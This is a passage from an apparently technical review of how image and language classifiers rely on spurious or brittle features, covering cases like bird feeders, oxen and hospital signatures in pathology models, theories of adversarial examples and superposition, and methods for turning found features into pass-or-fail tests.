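| Other animal off grass | −0.5, not cow (right) | −1.5, not cow (right) |

On the development pictures, both versions are 97.5% accurate, and grass is equally relevant in both. Yet one mistakes sheep in a pasture for cows, and the other misses cows in barns. A developer who knows only that grass is relevant can't tell which of these errors to expect. To find out, the developer needs pictures of grass without cows and of cows without grass.

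An ordinary test set contains few pictures that show the cue without the object, and sometimes none. For example, ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes do not include bird feeders, so a classifier that labels every empty feeder "hummingbird" may lose no accuracy on the test set. If a camera is aimed at a feeder that hummingbirds visit 2% of the time, the same classifier will be wrong in 98% of the frames.

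### Cues that are enough on their own

The feeder is a real case. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 classes for spurious features they call harmful, meaning those that trigger the class even when the object is absent.

Their features are directions, which they found separately for each class. They multiply each last-layer activation by its output weight for the class, which gives a vector ψ(x) for each picture, and run PCA on the training pictures of that class alone. Component l then contributes

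αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) · [(ψ(x) − ψ̄) · vₗ]

to the class score, where vₗ is the component's direction and ψ̄ is the average of ψ over the class. The score is the sum of these contributions plus a constant.

Running PCA within one class keeps it from mixing shape and grass, which it does when run on all the toy pictures. Among cows, shape is always 1 and only grass varies, so the first component is grass. The original classifier gives grass a weight of 2, and this component contributes 0.1 for a cow on grass and −1.9 for a cow in a barn.

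Neuhaus and colleagues used an adversarially trained network because images optimised for an ordinary network look like noise. For each of the 128 components with the most variance, they started from a plain grey image and changed it to raise the component's contribution. For each class, they kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to that class. One researcher then looked for components that showed something other than the object, which took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person removed doubtful cases, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

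Some of these cues make the network assign a class to things that belong to no class in the dataset. It labels graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". Other cues make it mislabel pictures from a competing class. Jets of water appear more often with fireboats than with fountains, so the network labels many fountains "fireboat". The feeder causes both kinds of error, because the network also labels bees on a feeder "hummingbird".

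When Neuhaus and colleagues ranked neurons by average contribution, as Singla and Feizi had, the top five for "hummingbird" did not reveal the feeder. This may be because they used neurons instead of directions, or because they ranked the neurons differently from the directions. The feeder is clearly visible in only 15% of the training pictures, and ranking by average contribution favours features that most pictures share. Ranking neurons by how much their contributions vary might have revealed the feeder.

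Spurious ImageNet is a dataset for testing other classifiers. It has 75 real photographs for each of 100 cues, all showing the cue without the object. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a random test picture of the class gets a higher probability for that class than a random cue-only picture does. A score of 1 means the class picture always gets the higher probability, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

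The adversarially trained network scored 0.630. ConvNeXt-L, a much more accurate classifier, scored 0.803 when trained only on the standard 1,000 classes. It scored 0.910 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which has separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus. A very large model with 89.8% ImageNet accuracy scored only 0.919. Because such different classifiers share the cues, Neuhaus and colleagues blame the training data more than any particular network.

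The scores don't measure how often a classifier would misclassify an ordinary photograph of a feeder. A picture entered the dataset only if at least two of four chosen classifiers had misclassified it. The adversarially trained network was one of those four and also ranked the candidates, so its low score partly reflects how the pictures were selected. The dataset also contains no pictures of objects without their usual cues, so a classifier could score 1 and still miss every hummingbird away from a feeder.

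### Oxen, carts and palm trees

Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens, their method for matching neurons to written concepts, to audit the "ox" class of a ResNet50v2, a more extensively trained ResNet-50. The concepts they treated as valid included curved horns, a wide muzzle and a large muscular body. The spurious ones included palm trees, carts, watermarks and Indian people, since many of the training photographs show farmers ploughing with oxen.

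Neurons for curved horns and for short, rough fur contributed to "ox" predictions, but so did neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people. The palm-tree neuron was also highly relevant for "thatch" and "bell cote", and the neuron for Indian people was highly relevant for "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw". A correlation found in one class's photographs may therefore be worth checking for in seemingly unrelated classes.

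They then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures that contained the cues but no ox, and compared their "ox" scores with those of real ox photographs. When the pictures showed one cue at a time, the AUC was above 0.98, so the classifier almost always scored a real ox photograph higher than a generated picture. When they showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the classifier's five highest-scoring classes for over half of them.

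A developer who had tested the three cues separately might have dismissed them all. But their contributions add up, as shape and grass do in the cow classifier, and the cues are likely to occur together in photographs of rural India. Still, a class can rank in the top five of 1,000 without being the classifier's answer, and an AUC of 0.91 means that real oxen usually scored higher. The generator may also have added unrequested details that raise the score, such as muddy fields, so real photographs of handcarts would be a better test.

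Dreyer and colleagues extended the audit to 26 other ImageNet classes and found relevant neurons for spurious or background concepts in every one. Snow contributed to predictions of "shovel", a child to "screwdriver" and an African American person to "steel drum". The standard is strict, because a single such neuron is enough to count against a class, and perhaps no large image classifier would pass. The audit shows that these cues contribute to the predictions, but not whether they cause errors. Testing that would require pictures of snow without shovels and of shovels without snow.

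### Cues in the data and cues in the model

If the cues come from the training data, a developer could look for them there. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) do this with an SAE trained on the activations of CLIP rather than those of the classifier under development. The SAE features describe what is in the photographs. In ImageNet, about 75% of the pictures of leatherback sea turtles show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater.

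To separate the turtle from its surroundings, they mask parts of each picture and measure how well the rest matches the class name. For concept c and class y, they compute

necessity = average of P(y | whole picture) / P(y | picture without c)

sufficiency = average of P(y | only c) / P(y | whole picture)

where P is CLIP's similarity between picture and name. Concepts for which the mean of the two scores is well above the class average are *target* concepts, such as the shell. The rest are *context*. A context concept counts as a *bias* if its average activation in the class is more than one standard deviation above the mean for context concepts.

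ConceptScope can find a bias even if the test set shares it, and it also identifies the photographs responsible. Its main weakness is that it relies on CLIP to determine which features are essential to a class. If CLIP associates sand with turtles, masking the sand lowers the match between the image and the turtle label, which brings sand closer to being classified as essential.

An imbalance in the data doesn't prove that a classifier uses it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests whether text classifiers do. The candidate cues come from the training text rather than from hidden features. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. The researchers then test the classifier on patterns that reliably go with a label. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the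 correct label, a different one checks the rewrites, and the researchers measure how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. In a manual check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label.

On MNLI, a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another, ten patterns passed the statistical tests, including negation words and heavy word overlap between the two sentences. The language model BERT depended on nine of them. RoBERTa, a later version of BERT with more pretraining, depended on six, although both models had learned the task from the same data. Neither model depended on the pattern that pairs "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though it raised the odds of the label "contradiction" tenfold.

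The rewriting test is a useful check on hidden features because its candidate cues don't come from those features. It covers only cues that a line of code can detect, so it leaves out topic and style. Ravuru and Srivastava also note that a rewrite may change more than the intended pattern, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the pattern's own effect.

### Hospitals in pathology models

The most serious cases come from medicine. Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, and every laboratory cuts, stains and scans its slices a little differently. Developers increasingly build diagnostic software on foundation models, which are large networks trained once on many images and reused. The foundation model turns an image of a patch of tissue into an embedding, and a small classifier predicts the diagnosis from the embedding.

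de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 patches from five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings, and they defined a robustness index as

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

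with both counts summed over all patches. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier on its embeddings identified the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%.

This shows that the embeddings encode the hospital, but a diagnostic classifier could in principle ignore that information. So de Jong and colleagues also looked at the errors of a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours. If the hospital made no difference, about 20% of the neighbours responsible for a wrong answer would come from the same hospital as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest such neighbours did. The hospital therefore contributed to the errors, at least for this kind of classifier.

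*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026) extended the work to 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, and found robustness deficits in every model. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, reports that the models' features predict which hospital an image came from with 88–98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch "normal" because it had associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

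Training on more data seems to make foundation models more robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer models, cites a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness in the study by Kömen and colleagues, where robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. The differences between models also look stable, since *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) tested 20 models with a new measure and ranked them in much the same order on three benchmarks. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by choosing a more robust foundation model, but none removes it.

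An encoded signature does not always harm predictions. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, scanned the same prostate samples on two scanners and trained an SAE on the embeddings. The SAE features that best distinguished the scanners were largely different from those that best predicted a relapse within five years. A classifier trained to predict relapse from the original embeddings of one scanner's images performed about equally well on new patients' images from that scanner (AUC 0.682) and from the other (0.686).

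One reason is probably that the relapse classifier's training pictures all came from a single scanner, so the scanner could not have predicted relapse. In the malignant patch example, the hospital was correlated with the diagnosis in the training data. AUC also measures only how well a classifier ranks patients, so it would not change if a scanner raised every patient's score equally. The relapse classifier did worse on four sets of pictures made with other preparation or scanning protocols, where its AUC averaged 0.614. Scanner features may have little to do with that, because setting the 256 features most typical of the second scanner to zero, in the version of the classifier that used SAE features, raised the average on those sets only from 0.609 to 0.610.

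### Who decides that a cue is spurious?

In each of these studies, people or a model had to decide which cues were illegitimate. Singla and Feizi asked crowd workers, Neuhaus and colleagues relied on two reviewers, users of SemanticLens write their own lists, and ConceptScope uses CLIP. The definitions also differ. Singla and Feizi count a feature as core only if it is always part of the object, so the keys around a space bar are spurious. But a classifier that uses those keys will rarely go wrong, because hardly anyone photographs a space bar without a keyboard.

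Sometimes context is the only evidence in the picture. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that cropping often removes the object from ImageNet's test pictures of balance beams and hockey pucks. A classifier can then give the right label only by recognising the gymnast or the rink. Context also helps when the object is visible but unclear. In the earlier calculation with a blurry shape feature, adding grass raised accuracy from 84% to 94% on pictures like the training data. On a farm where cows stay on the grass, removing the grass feature would make the classifier less accurate.

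Whether a cue is acceptable depends on where the model will be used. Snow is reasonable evidence for a shovel in pictures of cleared driveways, but not in a garden centre's catalogue.

In UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 words and patterns that went strongly with positive or negative labels in two sets of film reviews, and the classifier depended on none of them. They consider this the correct result because a sentiment classifier is supposed to use words like these. But the test rewrites reviews without changing their sentiment, so a rewrite that removes one damning word has to leave or add other criticism. The classifier's answer would then stay the same even if it relied heavily on such words. The test can show that a classifier doesn't need a particular pattern, but it can't show whether the pattern is legitimate evidence.

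Some cues are unacceptable even if they are reliable. Dreyer and colleagues found that the ResNet50v2 used a neuron for dark-skinned people when classifying steel drums. In a toxicity dataset of online comments, six of the ten patterns found with UNMASK contained words for demographic groups, and both language models depended on them. A developer may want to rule out such cues because of how they affect people, whether or not they improve accuracy. Similarly, knowing which hospital a slide came from could improve the average prediction, because a specialist cancer centre sees more malignant tissue than a general clinic, but two patients with identical tissue could then get different diagnoses.

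## Do hidden features explain failures on altered or unfamiliar inputs?

Bird feeders, source tags and palm trees are easy to name, so a developer who suspects one of them can collect pictures to test it. Two other kinds of failure are harder to anticipate from a list of named features. In one, somebody changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier gives a different answer. In the other, a network handles each of two things separately but fails when they occur together.

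### Features that predict well but break easily

Adversarial perturbations might simply find random flaws in a network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they can also exploit features that really do predict the label. In their definitions, a feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The label y is +1 or −1. A feature is *useful* if

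E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over the data. It is *robust* if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to every picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature is *non-robust* if this second average is negative.

Suppose the shape of a cow has a usefulness of 0.7 and a faint grain in its coat has a usefulness of 0.9. Noise too weak to see can lower y · f by at most 0.1 for the shape but by 2 for the grain. Under attack, the average of y · f is 0.6 for the shape and −1.1 for the grain, so the grain now tends to indicate the wrong answer. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness on unaltered images, where the grain scores higher than the shape.

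Non-robust features differ from spurious ones. A spurious feature such as grass stops predicting "cow" when the cows move indoors, whereas a non-robust feature such as the grain might be present on every cow on every farm. Testing on pictures from a new region would then never expose the network's reliance on it.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist by building a training set in which the labels look wrong. For each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, they chose a target class at random, added a tiny perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the picture to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looks like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing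 and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. The new network had therefore learned features from the perturbations, which people can't see, that helped it classify normal pictures.

A second version of the experiment makes it unlikely that the perturbations worked by adding faint but visible cat features to each picture, which would also explain the result. In this version, every class had one fixed wrong label, so every dog, for example, was labelled "cat". A network that learned the visible features would call real dogs cats and score close to zero on normal pictures, but accuracy was 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%.

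Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, training a new network in the ordinary way on pictures altered to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. It resisted attacks much better than a network trained on the original pictures. This result has held up less well. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 3 of 255 brightness levels, the new network got 42.2% right, against 3.7% for an ordinary one. At 8 levels it got 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network got 61.6%. The attacks on the new network again worked mostly through non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues explain this by suggesting that robust features are partly built out of non-robust ones, so a network can learn non-robust versions even from the altered pictures.

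*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) similarly suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A developer could perhaps name some of these features, but couldn't tell from the name "whiskers" that invisible noise can switch the feature on.

### Attacks that use no such feature

Not every adversarial perturbation relies on a predictive feature. Crawford and colleagues reasoned that networks trained on the same data should share a reliance on its features but not each other's flaws. They trained four more copies of each network from different starting values and measured how much a successful attack on the original changed the copies' combined output. If the change was less than a tenth of the typical difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes, the attack probably exploited a flaw specific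 to the original network.

By that measure, 64% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network exploited such flaws when the attacker could change each pixel by only one level. At eight levels, the share was 0.2%. The flaws seem to be easiest to exploit when the attacker can make only very small changes, with attacks relying on predictive features once larger changes are allowed. Crawford and colleagues also repeated the mislabelling experiment with perturbations designed not to work on the copies. The new networks scored 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing.

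The cutoff of a tenth is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect a gradual boundary between the two types. The experiment is consistent with what Ilyas and colleagues claimed, since they never said non-robust features were the only cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) goes further and questions whether non-robust features should count as features, arguing that a feature as useful as an ordinary one should also support good representations by itself.

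### How overlapping directions create a weakness

Superposition, the usual argument for sparse autoencoders, is another possible explanation for these failures. If a layer stores features in overlapping directions, changing one feature also changes the reading of others.

Take a layer with two units. The direction for cow shape is (1, 0) and the direction for a fence is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. The next layer reads shape by multiplying the activation vector by the shape direction, and reports a cow if the result is above 0.5. A sheep is slightly cow-shaped, so a picture of one has shape 0.3 and fence 0:

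h = 0.3 · (1, 0) = (0.3, 0)

The shape reading is 0.3, and the network correctly reports no cow. Now an attacker changes the pixels so that the fence feature rises to 0.4, while shape itself stays the same:

h = (0.3, 0) + 0.4 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.54, 0.32)

The shape reading is now 0.54, and the network classifies the sheep as a cow. If the two directions had been at right angles, the reading would have stayed at 0.3.

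One overlapping feature is not much of a weakness, because raising shape directly by 0.2 would have had almost the same effect. The trouble comes from having many. If the attacker can push the features by a total amount ε (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the most the shape reading can rise is

ε · √(1 + Σⱼ cⱼ²)

where cⱼ is the cosine between the shape direction and the direction of feature j. With the fence alone this is 1.17ε. With 200 other features that each have a cosine of 0.2, it is 3ε. In ordinary pictures only a few of the 200 are active at once and their effects are small. An attacker can activate all of them slightly, in whichever direction helps.

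*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested whether networks become more vulnerable to adversarial attacks when they store more features than they have units, which is called superposition. It used tiny networks that compress a list of features into fewer units and then restore it. The attacks could change the input by up to a tenth of its average size. As superposition set in, the damage from the attacks more than tripled, closely following the number of features per unit. The paper did not conclude that superposition causes adversarial examples in practice, and it noted that there were compelling theories that don't involve superposition.

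### What the two accounts predict

| Question | If non-robust features are the cause | If overlapping directions are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Can perturbations teach a new network the real classes? | Yes, since they contain predictive features | Only if the features they activate are themselves predictive |
| When does an attack on one network work on another? | When both have learned the same brittle features | When both have arranged their directions in a similar way |
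| Does giving every feature its own direction stop the attacks? | No, since the brittle features are still in the data | Yes, at that layer |
| Does ordinary training on cleaned data give a robust network? | Yes | Not necessarily |

The accounts are compatible, because a brittle feature in the data can also overlap with other features inside the network. The remaining question is how much brittleness and overlap each contribute to the failures.

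In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) provide the cleanest test of whether overlap between features makes a network vulnerable to attack. They trained small networks on an artificial task with no brittle features, in which each input number is evidence for one class and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. They could recompute the right answer after any change to the input, so they could tell whether an attack had fooled the network or changed the correct class.

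They first derived the best possible attack. To move the network from class j to class k, the attacker should change the input in the direction

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions along which the last layer reads the two classes. Each input number changes in proportion to the overlap between its own class and the difference wₖ − wⱼ, so the attack also alters evidence for classes that have nothing to do with j or k. Attacks found by the usual trial-and-improvement method matched this prediction closely, with cosines between 0.92 and 0.97. When the layer was wide enough to give each class its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

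In these networks, when the input numbers were independent of each other, different starting values led to different arrangements of directions, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the arrangements were nearly the same and 98% of attacks transferred. If real networks behave like this, some of the network-specific flaws that Crawford and colleagues found could be overlaps that happened to form in one network and not in its copies, but nobody seems to have checked.

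These results show that overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable. The evidence that it matters much in real image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. With two units for ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the other eight classes, with a correlation of 0.89. For instance, changing the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". But with a layer this narrow, the network classified only 59% of normal pictures correctly. With ten units, accuracy rose to 89% and the correlation fell to 0.16. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that resistance to attacks was about equally low at every width. Removing most of the overlap in the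 last layer therefore did little to protect these networks. The experiment cannot show whether overlap in earlier layers is responsible.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suspect that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In tiny networks with 100 features and 20 units, they found that vulnerability increased with superposition, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They propose that the perturbations in the mislabelling experiment activate interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right. This would explain the experiment's result, but they did not test it.

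Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in a full-sized classifier, so they looked at an indirect sign of it. SAEs reconstructed the activations of a ResNet-18 better after adversarial training, which they take to mean that the network contained less superposition, but activations could be easier to reconstruct for other reasons. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bereska and others that estimated the number of features from how evenly activity spreads over an SAE, and found that the number can go up as a network becomes more robust. The two measures disagree, and nobody knows the true features of a full-sized classifier well enough to tell which measure is right for such a network.

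The argument over whether neurons are in superposition does not settle this either. A ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers, so its class directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, even if each neuron represents only one feature.

Other researchers look for a geometric cause. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that many types of network are easier to attack when images have more pixels. It also found that real data violate key assumptions of the theories that predict this, so the number of pixels is probably not the whole explanation. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes adversarial examples to the enormous variety of inputs that a network assigns to the same class. It argues that robust networks shrink this whole set, which would be unnecessary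 if ignoring a few brittle features were enough.

We think the mislabelling experiment is the strongest evidence about real photographs, because it has been repeated and because the alternative explanations for it also require the perturbations to carry useful information. Overlap is a proven mechanism, but its share of failures in ordinary classifiers is unknown.

### Familiar things in unfamiliar combinations

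Overlap might also cause errors without an attacker. If two features with similar directions are active together, the network may process both incorrectly. A developer could then look for risky combinations by comparing directions, before collecting any examples of them. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for language models.

In theory, a network can recover overlapping features perfectly if few are active at once and there is no noise. Lu and colleagues assume that real networks recover them imperfectly, and that the errors grow as the features overlap more. Their procedure has four steps.

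The developer first estimates a direction for each concept from examples that contain it. The estimate can be a single activation vector, an average over many contexts, or several directions for a concept as broad as a language.

Activation vectors also reflect the question type, topic and format, which can obscure the concept. The second step is therefore to group examples that share these properties and subtract the group's average from each vector.

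Next comes the interference score for a combination C:

CI(C) = maxᵢ (1/n) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

where a₁ to aₙ are the directions involved. For each direction, the developer adds up the sizes of its cosines with all the others and divides by n. The score is the highest result. Suppose the command "jump left twice" has cosines of 0.1 between "jump" and "left", 0.2 between "jump" and "twice", and 0.6 between "left" and "twice". The sums are 0.3 for "jump", 0.7 for "left" and 0.8 for "twice", so the score is 0.8/3, or about 0.27. If "left" and "twice" had a cosine of only 0.1, it would be 0.10.

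Finally, the developer ranks all the untested combinations by score and writes tests for those at the top.

Lu and colleagues score each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). If a developer tests the combinations in ranked order and, at each new failure, records the share of combinations tested so far that were real failures, PR-AUC is roughly the average of those shares. A random ranking scores the model's overall failure rate, which is the baseline, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

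### How well the ranking works

The first test used SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump left twice" that a model must translate into a sequence of actions. Lu and colleagues trained small transformers on between 4% and 80% of the possible commands and tested them on others. The ranking beat the baseline in all 11 settings where the models made neither too few nor too many mistakes to judge. In the setting with the strongest correlation between score and errors, the ranking scored 0.459 and the baseline 0.297. In another setting the gain was smaller, from 0.532 to 0.572.

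Longer commands are harder, but the pattern mostly remained among commands of equal length. In 11 of 13 settings, the score also correlated with errors more strongly than word frequency or co-occurrence did. To test whether the score captured anything specific to each model, Lu and colleagues trained 75 models on the same data with different starting values, then predicted each model's errors using its own ranking and the other 74 models' rankings. On average, a model's own ranking placed 42nd from the worst out of 75, compared with 38th expected by chance. This small but real advantage suggests that most of what the score picks up comes from the training data.

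The second test used questions with two steps, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. Lu and colleagues kept only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately, but Llama-3.2-3B still failed on 78.4% of the combined questions. The ranking scored 0.873, compared with a baseline of 0.784 set by that failure rate. It also scored above the baseline for two other models, with 0.836 against 0.786 for OLMo-7B and 0.699 against 0.603 for Qwen2.5-14B.

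Subtracting the group averages was essential. Without it, the ranking for Llama scored 0.778, slightly worse than chance, and the correlation between the score and correct answers changed from −0.21 to +0.18. Within each group of questions, a higher score still meant more errors, but the groups differed in both typical score and difficulty, so mixing them hid the pattern. Lu and colleagues identified the groups for Llama by eye from plots of the activations, and used a clustering algorithm for the other two models. A developer who chose the wrong groups could test the safest combinations first.

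The third test asked for facts in ten languages other than English. The method took the direction for each fact from the English question and the directions for each language from ordinary text in that language, so it needed no translated questions. For Llama-3.2-3B, the ranking beat the baseline in every language. The largest gain was in Dutch, from 0.219 to 0.419, and the smallest was in Korean, from 0.710 to 0.769. On two more models, the ranking beat the baseline in 19 of 20 cases. The exception was Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B, perhaps because that model learned many facts directly in Chinese and does not need to combine an English fact with a language.

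Predictions for whole categories, such as national capitals, were less reliable. On held-out facts, a higher score was associated with significantly lower accuracy in only five of the ten languages.

A correlation of −0.21 means the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether an answer is correct. This is enough to decide which questions to test first, but far too little to skip testing the rest. The method also needs some test results first, because Lu and colleagues used a tenth of the data to choose the layer. They did not intervene on the directions, so the overlap may not cause the errors. Concepts with similar directions tend to be similar in meaning, and questions that combine them could be harder for other reasons.

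Ranking combinations by overlap can also miss shortcuts. The cow classifier keeps shape and grass in separate neurons, so their cosine is 0 and the interference score is as low as it can be. But the classifier gets every cow off grass wrong, because it gives grass too much weight. A search for shortcuts, in turn, would not find two features that interfere. Lu and colleagues tested the score only on language models, so whether it would work for photographs is also unknown.

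### What a list of named features leaves out

Developers usually drop neurons that they cannot label. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, some of those neurons may respond to patterns that people cannot see but that help the network predict, and these may be the neurons an attacker would use. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network while the network relies on such patterns.

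The choice of network to inspect can also hide the problem. Singla and Feizi, and later Neuhaus and colleagues, searched adversarially trained networks for spurious features. Adversarial training discourages the use of non-robust features, so a list of features found in these networks will probably miss many that an ordinary network uses.

A developer can at least measure how much the list of named features leaves out by ablating every feature not on it and testing the classifier again. If accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, the named features are not enough to explain the classifier's performance. If accuracy stays at 95%, they are enough for the pictures in the test set, but an attack could still exploit the ablated features when they are active in the full classifier.

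A complete and correctly named list of features would still not show which directions overlap, but for the last layer, the developer can calculate the overlap directly from the weights, without labels or pictures. A large cosine between "sheep" and "cow" is a reason to test that pair, although the results with vision transformers suggest that small cosines do not guarantee safety. To find out whether invisible noise can fool the classifier, the developer still has to attack it, which works just as well without named features.

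## How do the features found become tests and evidence for approval?

A list of suspicious features is of little use to an approving authority, or to whoever later retrains the model, unless each feature comes with a test that a model can pass or fail. The developer states what the model should do, produces inputs that vary only that feature, sets a threshold for passing, then runs the test and records the result.

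### A test for grass

Adding or removing grass should never change the cow classifier's answer. Software engineers call this kind of rule, which decides whether a test has passed, an oracle. The developer can apply this one without knowing the right label, by comparing the answers with and without grass. However, a classifier that ignores grass and gets every animal wrong would also pass, so ordinary accuracy tests are still necessary.

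The test pictures have to include both cows with the grass removed and other animals with grass added, because a classifier that relies on grass may fail on only one kind.

Photographing the same cow in two places gives realistic pairs, but the light will probably change too. Editing the grass out of a photograph can leave traces, and an image generator may also alter the animal. Whatever the method, someone has to check the pairs and discard any in which more than the grass has changed.

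The developer also has to decide how many changed answers to tolerate. Suppose the limit is 1 pair in 100. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no changed answer in n random pairs is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. So 299 pairs with no changes support the claim "below 1%" with 95% confidence. With one change, the same claim needs 473 pairs. The developer should set these numbers before running the test. The claim covers only the kinds of farm in the sample.

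The record of each test should contain the model version, the feature, how the developer found it, the pictures, the threshold and the result. It should define the feature by its pairs of pictures rather than by a neuron's number, because the same neuron may respond to something else after retraining, but the developer can still use the pictures to test the new model.

Dreyer and colleagues used generated pictures without oxen, which came close to such a test but had no pass mark. When the developer doesn't have time to run every candidate test, a ranking like the one from Adversarial Concept Search can help decide which combinations to test first.

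### Generating the pairs automatically

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, a tool that automates most of this work. Detect changes the hidden features of an image generator, not those of the model under test.

The generator is StyleGAN, a network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures. On the way it computes 9,088 values, called style channels, many of which control one visible property, such as the height of the eyebrows or the colour of the light. In the main experiment, the model under test decides whether the person in a portrait is wearing glasses. Detect proceeds as follows:

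1. It generates a face and records the model's score for "glasses".
2. It computes the slope of that score with respect to every style channel, working backwards through the tested model and then through the generator. In each of the generator's early and middle layers it keeps the 15 channels with the steepest slopes, and in each of the last layers it keeps 5.
3. It shifts these channels one at a time by a fixed amount, in the direction that should lower the model's confidence, and generates a new face each time.
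4. If the score changes by more than a threshold, a vision-language model receives the old face, the new face and a map of the differences, and judges whether the glasses have changed. A majority vote over several faces settles whether the channel is relevant to the task.

A feature is irrelevant if changing it never changes the correct label. Chen and colleagues call an irrelevant feature spurious if, for some pair of pictures x and x′ that differ only in that feature,

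|F(x′) − F(x)| > τ, with τ = 0.4 · |F(x)|

where F is the score. A change of more than 40% therefore counts as a failure of robustness. For relevant features, Detect runs another search, which adjusts the size of the change until the model's answer just flips. If the glasses are still plainly there and the model no longer reports them, it has failed to generalise.

A flag under the 40% rule is evidence that the score depends on the feature, but the answer may not have changed. In the version of the cow classifier with the score s + g − 0.5, a cow on grass scores 1.5, so τ is 0.6. Removing the grass lowers the score by 1, which the rule flags, yet the answer is still "cow". The threshold also varies with the picture's score. A feature that adds 0.1 is not flagged on a picture that scores 1.5, but it is flagged on one that scores 0.2, where τ is only 0.08. A developer who uses such a rule should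 separately report the cases where the label changes.

Chen and colleagues compared two models that both recognise glasses with over 99% accuracy, and found differences in their features that test-set accuracy does not reveal. One model was a ResNet-50 trained in full on the task. The other was SWAG, a vision transformer chosen for its reported robustness, and they trained only its last part. Of the channels that strongly affected the score, 65% were relevant for the ResNet and 41% for SWAG. The ResNet's spurious features included the style of the frames, eyebrow height and clothing, and SWAG's included face width and light intensity.

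The exact percentages are less certain because Chen and colleagues counted only channels that mattered for more than one face. This removed 24% of the influential pictures for the ResNet and 68% for SWAG, so the SWAG result is based on about a third of its influential pictures.

They also tried clustering heatmaps, the method Lapuschkin and colleagues had used to find the source tags on horse pictures. It did not help here, at least in their own reimplementation, because the heatmaps kept highlighting the whole area around the glasses. Nobody can tell from that whether the model responds to the lenses or to the eyebrows just above them. A tag in the corner of a photograph is much easier to separate from a horse.

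### What the generator cannot draw

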